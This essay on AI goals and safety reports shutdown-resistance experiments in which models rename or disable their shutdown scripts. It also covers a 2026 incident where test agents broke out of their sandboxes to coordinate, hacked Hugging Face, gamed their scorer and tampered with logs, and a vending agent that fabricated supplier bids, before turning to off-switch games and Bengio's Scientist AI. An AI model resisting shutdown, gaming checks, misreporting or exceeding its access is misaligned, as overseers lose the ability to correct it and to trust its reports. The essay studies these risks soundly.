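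The result is also a problem for Drexler. A short list of maths problems is about as bounded as a task can be, yet a model still had a reason to keep running until it finished. Bounding a task limits how long that reason lasts but does not remove it.

When the researchers used the user prompt to tell the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when they added that it should comply even if this interfered with the task. Its rate dropped to 2% only when they said that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction".

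Rajamanoharan and Nanda then looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They rebuilt the test and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro through it 1,000 times. Under their stricter measure, the model complied only if its next action was to run the command that would trigger the shutdown, which it did in 7% of runs. When they warned it that a shutdown message might come and that it must obey, it complied in 84%. In the other runs, it did things like look through the files, or try to rename the script or remove its permission to run. Whenever it failed to comply, its written reasoning mentioned the need to finish the task or at least save its progress.

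They next stated explicitly that shutdown came before everything else, and that complying meant continuing to run the command. Gemini now obeyed in all 1,000 runs, and in another 1,000 when told it would be wiped and replaced with a newer model. The same instructions worked every time on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. Finally, they restored the original instructions but ordered the shutdown only after the model had handed in its answers. All three models complied every time. This supports part of Drexler's argument, because the resistance disappeared once there was no task left to finish.

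Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive to survive. They see the danger as one of accidents rather than misalignment. They do not claim that their wording would work in other settings, and even in the rebuilt test, the original experimenters' clarified prompts worked less well than theirs.

A commenter on their post objected to this explanation, arguing that a model that resists shutdown to finish its task is already reasoning as instrumental convergence predicts. Clear instructions may override such reasoning in foreseen cases, the commenter added, but nobody can write an instruction for every case. One of the researchers replied that a model can reason this way about its current task without having any general tendency to preserve itself, and that the experiment is evidence only of reasoning about the task.

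The commenter has the stronger argument on whether an assignment keeps a general system safe, because a model can disable its shutdown script just to finish some sums. It is less clear whether a model that does this is opposing its makers. In 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The figure was 89% when it had been warned beforehand. If a model treats the shutdown as an obstacle the testers want it to get past, it has misunderstood them rather than defied them. Thorstad adds that the original study covered a single task in which resistance could do no significant harm, and that most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4.

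### Agents told to pass a security test

The misconduct in both of those studies stayed inside a test, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked a real company. OpenAI had given them cybersecurity problems, some of them unsolvable, and an automated scorer judged their answers. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep programs away from outside systems. About 1,200 of them still communicated through an unauthorised message board, and in the course of their work they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

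OpenAI invited a small team from the research nonprofit METR to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing the answers. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports that the agents found a universal cheat for the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

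According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some agents said they were sacrificing themselves for the swarm. One wrote "We should obey collective", stalled for a while, and then ran an experiment that caused its own attempt to fail, which an agent bent on its own success would not have done. This motive is neither hatred of people nor a wish to survive.

OpenAI wanted the agents to solve security problems, but they worked on getting the scorer to approve their answers. These aims lead to different behavior when a problem is impossible, because cheating is then the only way to get a good score. Even when a task is definite and the model has no freedom to choose another, people cannot assume that it will pursue exactly the task they wrote down.

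The incident also comes closer to opposition than the vending study does, because makers who cannot trust a score or a log are less likely to notice what they need to correct. On METR's reading, though, the agents deceived OpenAI in order to beat a test. Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That may be fair about what the agents could do together, but a takeover would also require a goal beyond the test.

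These cases suggest that assigning a task to a general system defines its purpose but doesn't limit what it can do to achieve it. Unlike a chess engine, an agent with email and a web browser has no fixed list of moves, so whoever assigns its task has to foresee the bad ones and rule them out. The best results in the shutdown test came from people who had already seen the problem and could write an instruction to address it.

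The cases also count against half of the critical rationalists' claim. The agents that formed a cartel, and those that studied the scorer to deceive it, were strategic in the ordinary sense because they considered how others would respond. They may still have lacked creativity in Deutsch's sense, since none of this required a new explanation of how the world works. But if systems without that kind of creativity can plan against people this well, their lack of it gives people little protection.

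### What bounded services would have changed

Supporters of Drexler can fairly object that nobody in these cases had built what he described. The researchers and OpenAI gave general models tools and a goal. A vending business in Drexler's style might have had one service to look for suppliers, another to suggest prices and a third to handle refunds under the owner's rules. None of these jobs would have required emailing a competitor. A program that solves maths problems does not need access to the script that switches it off. If the developers had withheld that access, the program's reasoning about shutdown would not have mattered.

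This reply is strong for the vending machine and the maths problems, where a simpler design could have done the same job without the extra freedom. It is weaker for the security test, because a system that finds flaws in software has to be good at breaking into computers. Its developers cannot make it safe by leaving that ability out, so they have to confine it, and the sandboxes were an attempt to do so.

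Drexler also holds that collusion between AI systems is fragile and that developers can easily disrupt it. He would use systems that differ from one another, and fixed components that cannot negotiate or adapt to each other's plans. The vending cartel was fragile in this way, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated for several days even though this somewhat hurt their own results. They all came from one company and were taking similar tests, so they lacked the diversity Drexler asks for, and they had found a way to communicate. His conditions may therefore be right, but putting the agents in separate sandboxes, as OpenAI did, was not enough to meet them.

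Another difficulty is that many useful jobs need broad ability, as with the elevator that has to understand its passengers. Drexler accepts that translation needs it. A bounded service may well contain a general model, in which case developers have to limit what the model can access, remember and change. Those limits keep the assignment narrow, and they protect people only as well as developers enforce them through the system's design.

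### The pressure to loosen the bounds

Drexler thinks the practical incentives to build free-standing agents are surprisingly weak. He argues that companies and armies compete for results, and services can deliver those. He accepts that the need for speed in markets and on battlefields may lead people to hand over tactical control despite the risks. But he expects them to keep making strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can judge the advice AI systems give.

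Most decisions in a vending business are small and frequent, like whether to refund a customer for a bad bag of crisps, and an owner who had to approve each one might as well run the business herself. Soltes suggests the simplest way to assign responsibility is to hold managers liable for the agents they oversee. He adds that many of the promised savings begin to disappear "if a human must remain in the loop at every decision point". Owners could therefore give up control one minor decision at a time, without choosing to hand over the business.

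People who want money also have a reason not to bind AI systems to particular tasks. Someone who wants a text translated can use a system that only translates, but someone who wants to be richer has a use for an agent that will look for any way of making money. Andon Labs later ran Claude Opus 5 in a competitive version of the simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model reached a record average balance of $11,182 and fabricated supplier bids along the way. This was only a simulation, and the record balance does not prove that the dishonesty increased profits. Still, a company that compared agents by profit alone would have chosen this one.

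General models have also made unbounded systems easy to set up. Drexler meant his account both to describe how people already develop AI and to advise them to continue in the same way. The description still partly fits, since companies sell AI largely as products that do jobs for people. But he expected broad ability to come from many coordinated components, and a language model packs much of it into one system. A business can switch such a model from translating to managing a shop by changing a paragraph of instructions. Building a separate service for each job, with its own permissions and tests, takes more work, and customers may not notice the difference until something goes wrong.

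The shortage of human time also affects oversight. Drexler proposes that AI systems criticise and monitor one another, and the investigators of the Hugging Face attack did something similar. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because they thought it "completely infeasible" to analyse the records by hand in the time they had. They found the model unreliable at this kind of work. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it if it had.

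## The case that removing the purpose leaves the danger

If people cannot be sure of keeping a general system to its task, they could follow Deutsch and let it choose its own aims. Eli Tyre thinks this would probably end in human extinction. He comes from the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. He gave his reasons in *First Response to the Crit Rats about AI Risk*, a long reply to critical rationalists he had been arguing with on Twitter. The reply is undated, but judging by time stamps in its links, he almost certainly wrote it in early January 2021. It is a rough draft without a conclusion, but it begins with a summary of his opponents' view, and they seem to have agreed that the summary was about right.

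### What Tyre grants

Tyre accepts much of that view. He agrees that an AGI's goals would be ideas, held in memory like anything else it knows. He expects them to change, probably more than human goals do, because an AGI could edit its own code, whereas people cannot yet rewire their neurons. He also thinks locking his present values into an AGI would be abhorrent. It would be bad for the AGI, and bad for him too, since his values are only his best guess about what is good and are probably wrong in many ways. Ideally, he would like AGIs to help people work out what kind of universe they would want to live in if they thought about it carefully.

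These concessions matter because a common answer to the paperclip story is that any mind clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to question its goal. Tyre lets it do so freely, but he thinks the danger remains because of what it would use to answer the question.

He also simplifies by assuming that AGIs which wanted to destroy humanity would probably succeed, and by imagining a single AI that quickly becomes far more powerful than anything else, although he doesn't think that scenario is the most likely one. A reader could accept everything he says about goals and still be less afraid than he is, for example because she expects many AGIs to keep one another in check.

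### How a mind judges a goal

Tyre mainly argues that an agent needs some standard to decide whether to adopt a goal, and that its current goals supply at least part of that standard. He asks critical rationalists who disagree to describe, in similar detail, how else an agent could decide.

His example is a college student who plans to become a doctor but is having second thoughts. The student might ask whether he would be happier as a philosopher, a programmer or a hermit. He might check how much doctors earn, or whether he could save more lives, as he has heard, by working in finance and giving a tenth of his salary to fight malaria. He might also notice that he has been assuming his parents will only really love him if he becomes a doctor like his father, and decide not to live by their wishes.

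In each case the student criticises the goal of becoming a doctor, and he may well give it up. But each criticism depends on something else he cares about, such as happiness, saving lives, money or independence. If he did not care about money, learning what doctors earn would not affect his choice.

Suppose someone tells the student that he should spend his life painting things orange, because then there would be more orange things in the world. The reasoning is valid, but the student will ignore it because he does not care how many orange things there are. Tyre concludes that an argument for a goal can only persuade someone who already wants something that the goal would serve.

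He thinks this also applies to people who don't weigh up consequences. Someone who cares about virtue may ask whether always being honest is virtuous, rather than what honesty will achieve, but she is still judging a possible goal by a standard she already holds.

The critical rationalists argued that people can overcome what evolution gave them, since a person can learn to find skydiving exhilarating instead of terrifying. The example does show this, but it also fits Tyre's account quite well. People who are afraid of heights usually jump out of aeroplanes because they want excitement, want to be brave, or have friends who do it, so they are using one inclination to overcome another.

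A better counterexample might be a person who takes up bell-ringing to please a friend and ends up loving it for its own sake. Her love of bells developed without her ever judging it by her earlier goals. Tyre could reply that this change didn't come from criticism, so his claim about criticism survives. But he also says that one can trace all of an agent's current goals back to the ones it began with through a chain of reasons. The bell-ringer suggests that this is too strong, because some of the links may be habit or accident. This is little reason to hope that a free AGI will become good, though, since a goal that arises by accident could as easily be a bad one.

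### Where the reasons run out

The student can also criticise the standards he is using. If he wants to be a doctor for the money, he can ask whether money is worth wanting. He will probably answer by thinking about security, holidays or gifts to charity, and he can then ask whether those are worth wanting.

Tyre gives the example of Bob, who tries to persuade Alice to buy a Prius instead of a Hummer for the sake of future generations. Alice says she does not care about future generations. Bob can argue that she should, but he must appeal to something else in her, such as a dislike of suffering or a sense of fairness. If he finds nothing of the kind, he cannot persuade her.

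This cannot go on forever. Tyre thinks it ends either in final goals or in a circle of goals that support one another. Someone might value friendship because it makes him happy, and happiness because it makes him better company for his friends. Tyre thinks such a circle works much like a single final goal, since the agent's other goals can depend on it while it depends on nothing outside itself.

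By "justified", Tyre means only that one goal is the reason an agent cares about another. His argument would work just as well if nobody could prove that the first goal is correct. He anticipates the objection that he is demanding a foundation for goals, which critical rationalists may raise because they follow Popper in holding that nobody can ever justify a belief.

Tyre calls the goals an agent has at the beginning of the chain "seed goals". He claims that they constrain where the agent's criticism can lead, although it may drop some of them. He is unsure whether any consistent agent could drop them all. Two minds could therefore reason equally well, hear the same arguments, and finish with different aims because they started with different seed goals. He adds that some sets of goals, including a paperclip maximiser's, would lead an agent to keep them even if it could criticise them freely.

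### A mind that starts with no goal

Critics think it is impossible to build an AGI without any starting dispositions and let it find its own way, or at least that doing so would not produce a mind. This approach might seem safest if starting dispositions are so important.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Created Already in Motion* (2008). He imagines a mind that believes there is a toddler on the train tracks, and that pulling toddlers off train tracks is "fuzzle", a made-up word for whatever one ought to do. The mind will not act unless it already has some mechanism that turns the thought "this is fuzzle" into action. Adding the belief that it is fuzzle to do fuzzle things won't help, because the mind would need a mechanism to act on that belief too. Yudkowsky takes the idea from a dialogue by Lewis Carroll, in which a tortoise accepts every premise of a proof, and every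 rule that would connect them to the conclusion, but never draws the conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that "you can't argue fuzzleness into a rock", because no argument can make a mind out of something that does not already respond to arguments.

A system with no standards at all would therefore have no reason to choose one goal over another, or to choose any goal. It could know every fact about medicine and finance and still have no reason to prefer a career in one to a career in the other. It would be safe, because it would also have no reason to attack people. Intelligence alone doesn't make a system want to survive or gain power, any more than it makes the system kind. But nobody would pay to build an AGI and then accept one that did nothing. Its makers would give it a starting disposition to make it act, perhaps a preference for new information or a tendency to look for better ways of doing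 things.

Yudkowsky writes in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) that some people, including his younger self, have dreamed of creating a perfectly free AI that could arrive at virtue by itself. One version of this hope is that a superintelligence with no goal would learn that other beings had created it to be of use to them. Seeing that they have purposes and it has none, it would adopt theirs, since it would have no reason not to.

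The last step in this story does not follow from the facts before it. A machine with no reason to refuse its makers might also have no reason to help them. To get from "they want this" to "I will do it", it must already treat what other beings want as a reason to act, or see its lack of purpose as a problem it ought to solve. A person who learned that her parents had made great sacrifices for her might feel she owed them something, but only because she is capable of gratitude. If the makers give the machine a similar tendency, it may well help them, but then it started with a disposition.

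Assuming that the machine would be perfectly rational doesn't help. If "rational" means very good at predicting what will happen and finding ways to achieve its goals, the machine still needs goals. If it means having the goals it ought to have, the builders must work out how to build such a machine, which is the problem they hoped to avoid.

Not knowing what the machine would choose also gives no basis for reassuring odds. Someone might list altruistic, impartial and selfish as the possibilities and give it a two in three chance of being friendly. Someone else could list only selfish and unselfish and get one in two. A third person could count every selfish aim separately and conclude that friendliness is very unlikely. Each estimate depends only on how the person divided up the possibilities, so none of them is evidence about the machine.

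So a mind built without a goal either has no standard and does nothing, or has one that its makers may not have thought about much. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to start with a blank mind, but less so for Deutsch's followers. They accept, in Tyre's paraphrase, that an AGI would have some predispositions because of the details of its design, but they say it could overcome them. If Tyre is right about how minds criticise goals, though, it would have to use other predispositions to do so. If its makers don't choose these carefully, they will be whatever the design and training happen to produce.

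### Why moral arguments work on people

People do change one another's minds about right and wrong, and Deutsch's hopes for AGIs depend on this. Tyre thinks it works because humans share traits that don't come from culture, including loneliness, empathy, a dislike of pain, an innate sense of fairness, a wish to be liked, and social emotions such as embarrassment, guilt and shame.

Much ordinary moral argument relies on responses such as empathy, a sense of fairness and shame. When a parent asks a child who has hit someone "How would you like it if he did that to you?", she is relying on the child to dislike pain and to feel some of another child's. If she points out that the child would complain if anyone treated him that way, she is appealing to fairness. If others are watching, he may also feel ashamed. A child with none of these responses could understand every word, and might agree that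 he would not like it, without seeing why this should stop him.

Tyre uses himself as another example. He is moved by the idea of civilisation as a grand project in which each generation learns more and makes life better, and he suspects that many critical rationalists are too. When he looks for the reason, he finds pride, compassion, defiance of an indifferent universe, and a sense of duty to those who resisted the Nazis and fought slavery, rather than a single basic principle. He thinks evolution produced these reactions to solve particular problems of survival and cooperation. "You don't get them for free", he writes, and he doubts that he could persuade a creative mind that lacked most of them to value what he values.

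Some of what he values has a more practical defence. Free speech, for instance, helps a society find its mistakes and come up with new ideas. But Tyre points out that this defence will only persuade someone who cares whether society finds its mistakes. A powerful AGI could agree that free speech is good for human societies and not care whether they do well.

The blog Rationally Speaking (2013) reaches a similar view while criticising Yudkowsky. It quotes his claim that moral judgement is logic "all the way down", and replies that he has assumed that life and consciousness are better than paperclips. According to the blog, the biology of conscious social animals supports that assumption, but logic and physics do not. If so, an intelligent being that was not a social animal might not share it.

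Even social animals might not all share the same morality. Tyre illustrates how far two moralities could differ with the aliens in Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*. Their ancestors produced far more young than they could feed, and the tribe ate most of the young so that the survivors got more food. Anyone who hid a child was cheating, and the others punished them as traitors. Over time the aliens developed honour, friendship and concern for the tribe, much as humans did, but these built on the feelings that enforced the killing. Their word for "good" means "to eat children". Tyre asks what moral argument would convince them that eating children is evil. An appeal to loyalty or fairness might backfire, since they think sparing a child is unfair to everyone else.

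The aliens are fictional, so they can only show that such a morality is conceivable. Tyre also argues from real animals, whose urges are very different from ours. If people bred another species until it could reason as well as a human, he would expect it to keep many of its own urges. An AGI could differ from us even more, since it would not share our evolutionary history. He suggests that it might have an urge to take over computing resources or feel satisfaction at using memory efficiently, but adds that these guesses are not very plausible and that he has "close to no idea" what training would produce.

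That admission weakens his claim about what will happen by default. The fact that an AGI might lack human sympathies does not mean that it probably will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes much the same complaint as Goertzel about the wider debate. Bostrom remarks that an artificial mind need not care about group loyalty or reputation. The paper accepts this as a fair reply to anyone who thinks AI is bound to be moral, but argues that people then exaggerate the chance of hostile AI.

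How likely it is depends on how people make the AGI. Developers now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which is very different from picking a mind at random from all possible minds. A reader quoted in Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom* is encouraged that current models understand human values reasonably well, though he is less sure this will last as later stages of training come to matter more. Understanding a value is different from holding it, but a system that learned to imitate people might pick up some of their inclinations along with their knowledge. Tyre wrote before anyone could study this in models as capable as today's, and his argument does not rule it out.

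### Finding contradictions

A critical rationalist could reject Tyre's account of criticism. Popper's followers hold that an idea can be wrong because it contradicts another idea or fails to do what it is supposed to do. On this view, an AGI could find errors in its goals without judging them against a deeper goal.

*Questions about AGI's Importance*, an online discussion in which a critical rationalist defends this approach, gives an example. Suppose someone wants to persuade a forum's members of an idea, and another person suggests using a shovel. There are infinitely many ways to use a shovel. The criticism that a shovel has nothing to do with the problem rules them all out, and people can see this without a theory of value.

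The example shows that a single criticism can reject an infinite number of proposals at once. But the shovel is a bad idea only because of the particular problem the person has. If he wanted to dig a hole, it would be an excellent idea. Having a problem usually involves wanting something to be different, so the example looks more like an instance of Tyre's claim than an exception to it.

Contradictions are more promising. A slaveholder who believes that all men have a right to liberty, and also that he may own men, contradicts himself whatever else he wants. His critics can show him this without appealing to any goal of his except a reluctance to contradict himself. Even that reluctance may be common, because an agent with conflicting goals tends to waste effort undoing its own work, so almost any goal would give it some reason to resolve the conflict.

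But the slaveholder can resolve the contradiction by giving up either belief. He can free his slaves, or he can decide that not all men have a right to liberty, as many people in history did. Most of us think that freeing the slaves is the better answer, but not because it is more consistent. Tyre accepts that criticism will tend to remove contradictions from a set of goals, but he thinks that many very different sets would remain, and that a mind's starting dispositions help determine which one it reaches.

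To answer him, critical rationalists would have to show that consistency rules out much more than it seems to. They would need a reason to think that an AGI that resolved the conflicts among its aims and corrected its factual mistakes would also come to see indifference to people as a mistake. This could be true of an AGI that already had some concern for people but applied it unevenly, as humans often do, but it is much harder to see how it could be true of one that began with none.

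### Whether objective moral knowledge would be enough

Critical rationalists can also appeal to Deutsch's assumption that criticism tends to lead a mind towards objectively better moral ideas. An old objection is that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". Deep Dish, whose author largely shares Deutsch's view of knowledge, reports Deutsch's reply that nobody can derive a general factual claim from other facts either, so it would be unfair to demand from morality a kind of proof that physics cannot provide.

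This is a good answer to someone who says moral knowledge is impossible because it lacks foundations, but it does not show that different minds would converge on the same morality. In an objection printed in Deep Dish, the psychologist Lance Bush asks why keeping the "best" explanations would make people agree about values when it would not make them agree about favourite colours or the best music. Deep Dish expresses uncertainty about moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and declines to argue the point.

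Failure also corrects mistakes about physics in a way that it may not correct mistakes about morality. If an AGI has false beliefs about gravity, its rockets will crash, and since it wanted them to fly, it has a reason to think again. But an AGI's lack of concern for people may not make any of its plans fail, especially if it is powerful enough not to need their help. Critical rationalists would have to identify some failure that a ruthless mind would notice and care about. If they could point only to people's suffering, they would face the problem of the orange things again.

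The philosopher Leonard Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even if there are moral truths and a superintelligence would discover them, it might not act on them. It could be the best in the world at answering moral questions and writing ethics papers while wanting only to make paperclips. He compares it to an amoralist, a person who understands morality very well in theory but is completely unmoved by it. He suggests that psychopaths may be real examples.

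Some philosophers think judging and wanting are more closely connected. The strong form of moral internalism holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a motive to do it. If there are also moral truths that a superintelligence could know, it seems to follow that it would have a motive to be good. Both views have support among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey of the profession in which about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% towards internalism. He also thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so fewer people may hold both views than those figures suggest.

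Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what the judgement will cause. If an AI says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalists will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, because it lacked the motive that such a judgement requires. They may be right about the word "judgement", but the AI would still have killed everyone.

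Deutsch's followers could make a stronger case with an empirical claim that Dung attributes to the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton thinks that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and he cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. If he is right, an AI that developed high general intelligence would tend to become morally responsive too, and its makers could not easily remove one without damaging the other. A ruthless superintelligence would then be less likely, though still possible.

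It would also explain why many people seem to become kinder as they learn more about the world. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects the thesis partly because he thinks anyone who accepts it in practice can't see education and knowledge as ways to improve people morally. Tyre can reply that education improves people by informing the sympathy and sense of fairness they already have, and that it wouldn't improve a mind that lacked them. The evidence from humans fits both explanations.

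## The case for systems that hold no fixed goal and choose none

If Tyre is right, the makers of an AGI must choose its starting dispositions, because a mind without any would do nothing. But they could choose something other than a definite goal. Some researchers want to build systems that have no fixed goal to defend against correction and are not free to adopt one.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

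The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries about machines that treat their objective as certain. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because, as he puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He would rather build a machine that aims to do what people want but starts out unsure what that is.

*The Off-Switch Game*, by Russell, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), turns this idea into a simple game. A robot considering an action can bypass its off switch and act at once, switch itself off, or tell a human what it plans and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to maximise the value of the outcome to the human without knowing exactly what that value is.

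Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to clear out a cupboard of old papers. It estimates a 0.6 probability that this is worth +10 to its owner, and a 0.4 probability that it is worth -10 because she needs the papers. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the owner always judges rightly, she will allow the clear-out when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

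The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, although nobody has given it a rule about obedience. It treats her decision as information about what she wants. If it thought she pressed the switch at random half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth only 1 and it would do better to act.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a human always judges correctly, deferring to that human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

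Real people make mistakes. If the owner errs 40% of the time, she allows a good clear-out with probability 0.6, which contributes 0.6 × 0.6 × 10 = 3.6. She also allows a bad one with probability 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 0.4 × -10 = -1.6. Deferring is now worth 2, the same as acting at once. If she erred more often, ignoring her would serve her better by the robot's own estimate.

Sometimes ignoring a human is the right thing to do. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For adults they use a kinder model of error than a flat 40%, in which people mostly go wrong when little is at stake. If the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve, the advantage of deferring is then

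Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C)

Here σ² measures how uncertain the robot is, and E[π′] measures how much more readily the human allows an action as its value to her rises. |μ| is the size of the action's expected value, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and her choices closely follow her interests, but not when |μ| is large and the robot expects her to overrule it often.

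### What happens once the machine is certain

In the papers' example, deferring is better than acting, but only while the owner is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. The table shows how her margin for error shrinks as the robot becomes more confident.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Human error rate that removes the advantage |
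|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain what its owner wants gains nothing by letting her decide whether to switch it off, even if her judgment is perfect. If it expects her to make any mistakes, it has a reason to disable the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, reasoning that a robot that knows precisely what its owner wants should prevent her from acting against her own interests.

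That would be fine only if the robot were right, and a machine can be certain but mistaken. Its designers might have given it a faulty theory of how people's behaviour reveals their wishes, so that more evidence only makes it surer of the wrong answer. The game also assumes the robot can learn about its owner's wishes only from what she does with the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself. A useful assistant would have many other sources, and its reason to defer could weaken as it learned.

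Designers can't solve this by keeping the robot permanently unsure. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were less certain than their evidence warranted, the robots deferred more but produced less value for their owners. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the result as a fine balance, since a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

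Russell's machine does have one lasting aim, to serve people, and is unsure only what that involves. Deutsch's free mind could ask whether it should serve people at all, but Russell's machine must never conclude that it shouldn't. Deutsch would call that slavery if the machine were a person. The design also assumes that training can produce a machine with this aim and a sound idea of how human choices reveal human wishes, but the game does not explain how to train the aim into a system. Developers currently reward language models for answers that human raters approve of, which may teach a model what gets approval rather than what people want.

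### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would prefer a system that does not act in the world. In TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he describes "pure knowledge machines" that have "no self, no goal for themselves". He founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 to build one, which he calls Scientist AI.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as preferring one outcome to another. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference about which event occurs. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would be intelligent but have no goals and little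 ability to do anything except answer questions. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would use them to estimate how likely an answer is to be true.

A language model trained only to continue human text has no goals in this sense either. But it learns what people would write, including their lies and their fear of death. Developers then usually train it further to please its users. Bengio instead wants a system that models the world and treats human writing as evidence about it.

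### How Scientist AI is meant to be trained

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the training in more detail. Before training, another process rewrites the data to separate facts from claims. An article's statement that a drug works becomes a record that a certain author made this claim on a certain date. If someone writes that red is the best colour, the system learns only that this person said so. Only things like direct measurements, completed computations and proofs go in as facts.

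The system then has to explain the records. For every claim, the explanations it considers must include that the claim is true, and may include that the author was mistaken or had something to sell. To explain why many people say the drug works, the system has to estimate whether it does. Users can later ask it how likely the drug is to work, rather than what a doctor would say about it.

The training must also never reward the system for what happens as a result of its answers. Suppose a bank's customers read the system's forecasts, and developers kept whichever version was most accurate. A version that predicted a run on the bank might cause one, which would make its forecast correct. Selecting for accuracy this way could produce a system that steers events. Bengio and colleagues therefore train on a fixed set of data and forbid developers from choosing between versions based on how accurate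 their released forecasts were. The system can still predict the effects of its own answers, but training gives it no reason to prefer one effect to another.

When people use the system, separate code uses the predictor to estimate how likely an answer is to cause a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

### Could a predictor develop aims anyway?

A capable system might still develop hidden goals by accident during training. Bengio and colleagues address this risk with a mathematical bound. They call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the safety check in place, would make a serious harm too likely. The probability that training produces such a predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors that score equally well in training, and C is the most that training could multiply that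 share. If R were one in a billion and training could raise it a thousandfold, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The figures of one in a billion and a thousandfold are only illustrations. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to understate harm consistently over many questions, which few predictors would do by chance. They think C is small too, because nothing in the training rewards dangerous behaviour. But they do not measure R or C for a real system, and without those values the inequality is not very reassuring.

 

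C is the more doubtful of the two, because a system needs a good model of scheming to predict schemers well, and training might build planning abilities that the system could use for other purposes. Bengio and colleagues answer that a hidden planner would have to give wrong answers about harm repeatedly, and training penalises wrong answers. This is a good answer to the risk of a long campaign of deception, but it does not cover a disaster that takes only one or two wrong answers, a case they exclude from their argument. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express in words.

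### Where Scientist AI stands in 2026

Scientist AI is still largely a plan. The 2026 paper specifies what the process for separating facts from claims must achieve, but gives no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany for research staff and computing, and still described the system as under development.

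Bengio told CBS News (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*) that after the Hugging Face attack, he now expects things to go wrong sooner than he had thought. LawZero has therefore moved to shorter-term goals, to show that one can train AI without teaching it, almost systematically, to cheat.

Building such a system quickly may make it less safe. The 2025 proposal included a short-term plan to adapt an existing leading model into a monitor for other AI systems, and a long-term plan to train a new system from scratch. The argument for a predictor without aims applies much better to the long-term plan, because the short-term plan starts from a model that has already learned to imitate people.

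### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues explain in their 2025 proposal how even a perfect predictor could become part of an agent. A user could ask the predictor what an agent would do to achieve some goal, have another program carry out the answer, feed in what happened, and ask again.

The owner of a vending business, for instance, could have a program repeatedly ask a predictor which email to a customer would make her the most money, then send that email. If the honest answer is an email that invents a refund policy, the program will send it. The predictor has no goal of making money, but the combined system pursues profit much as the vending agents did. If the program asked which action would make the business most likely to keep running, the answer might be one that stops anyone from shutting it down.

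Bengio and colleagues would have the predictor check each proposed action for harm and block the risky ones. This may work well if the owner leaves the check in place, but someone who controls the software could remove it, so the researchers also call for security measures and laws. The 2026 paper states that its guarantees do not prevent people from using the predictor in an agent, and LawZero is itself researching such agents.

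The objection is compatible with the claim that the predictor would not turn on its makers, but it shows that the claim is less reassuring than it seems, because the danger can return through whatever people connect to the predictor. Drexler's services have the same weakness.

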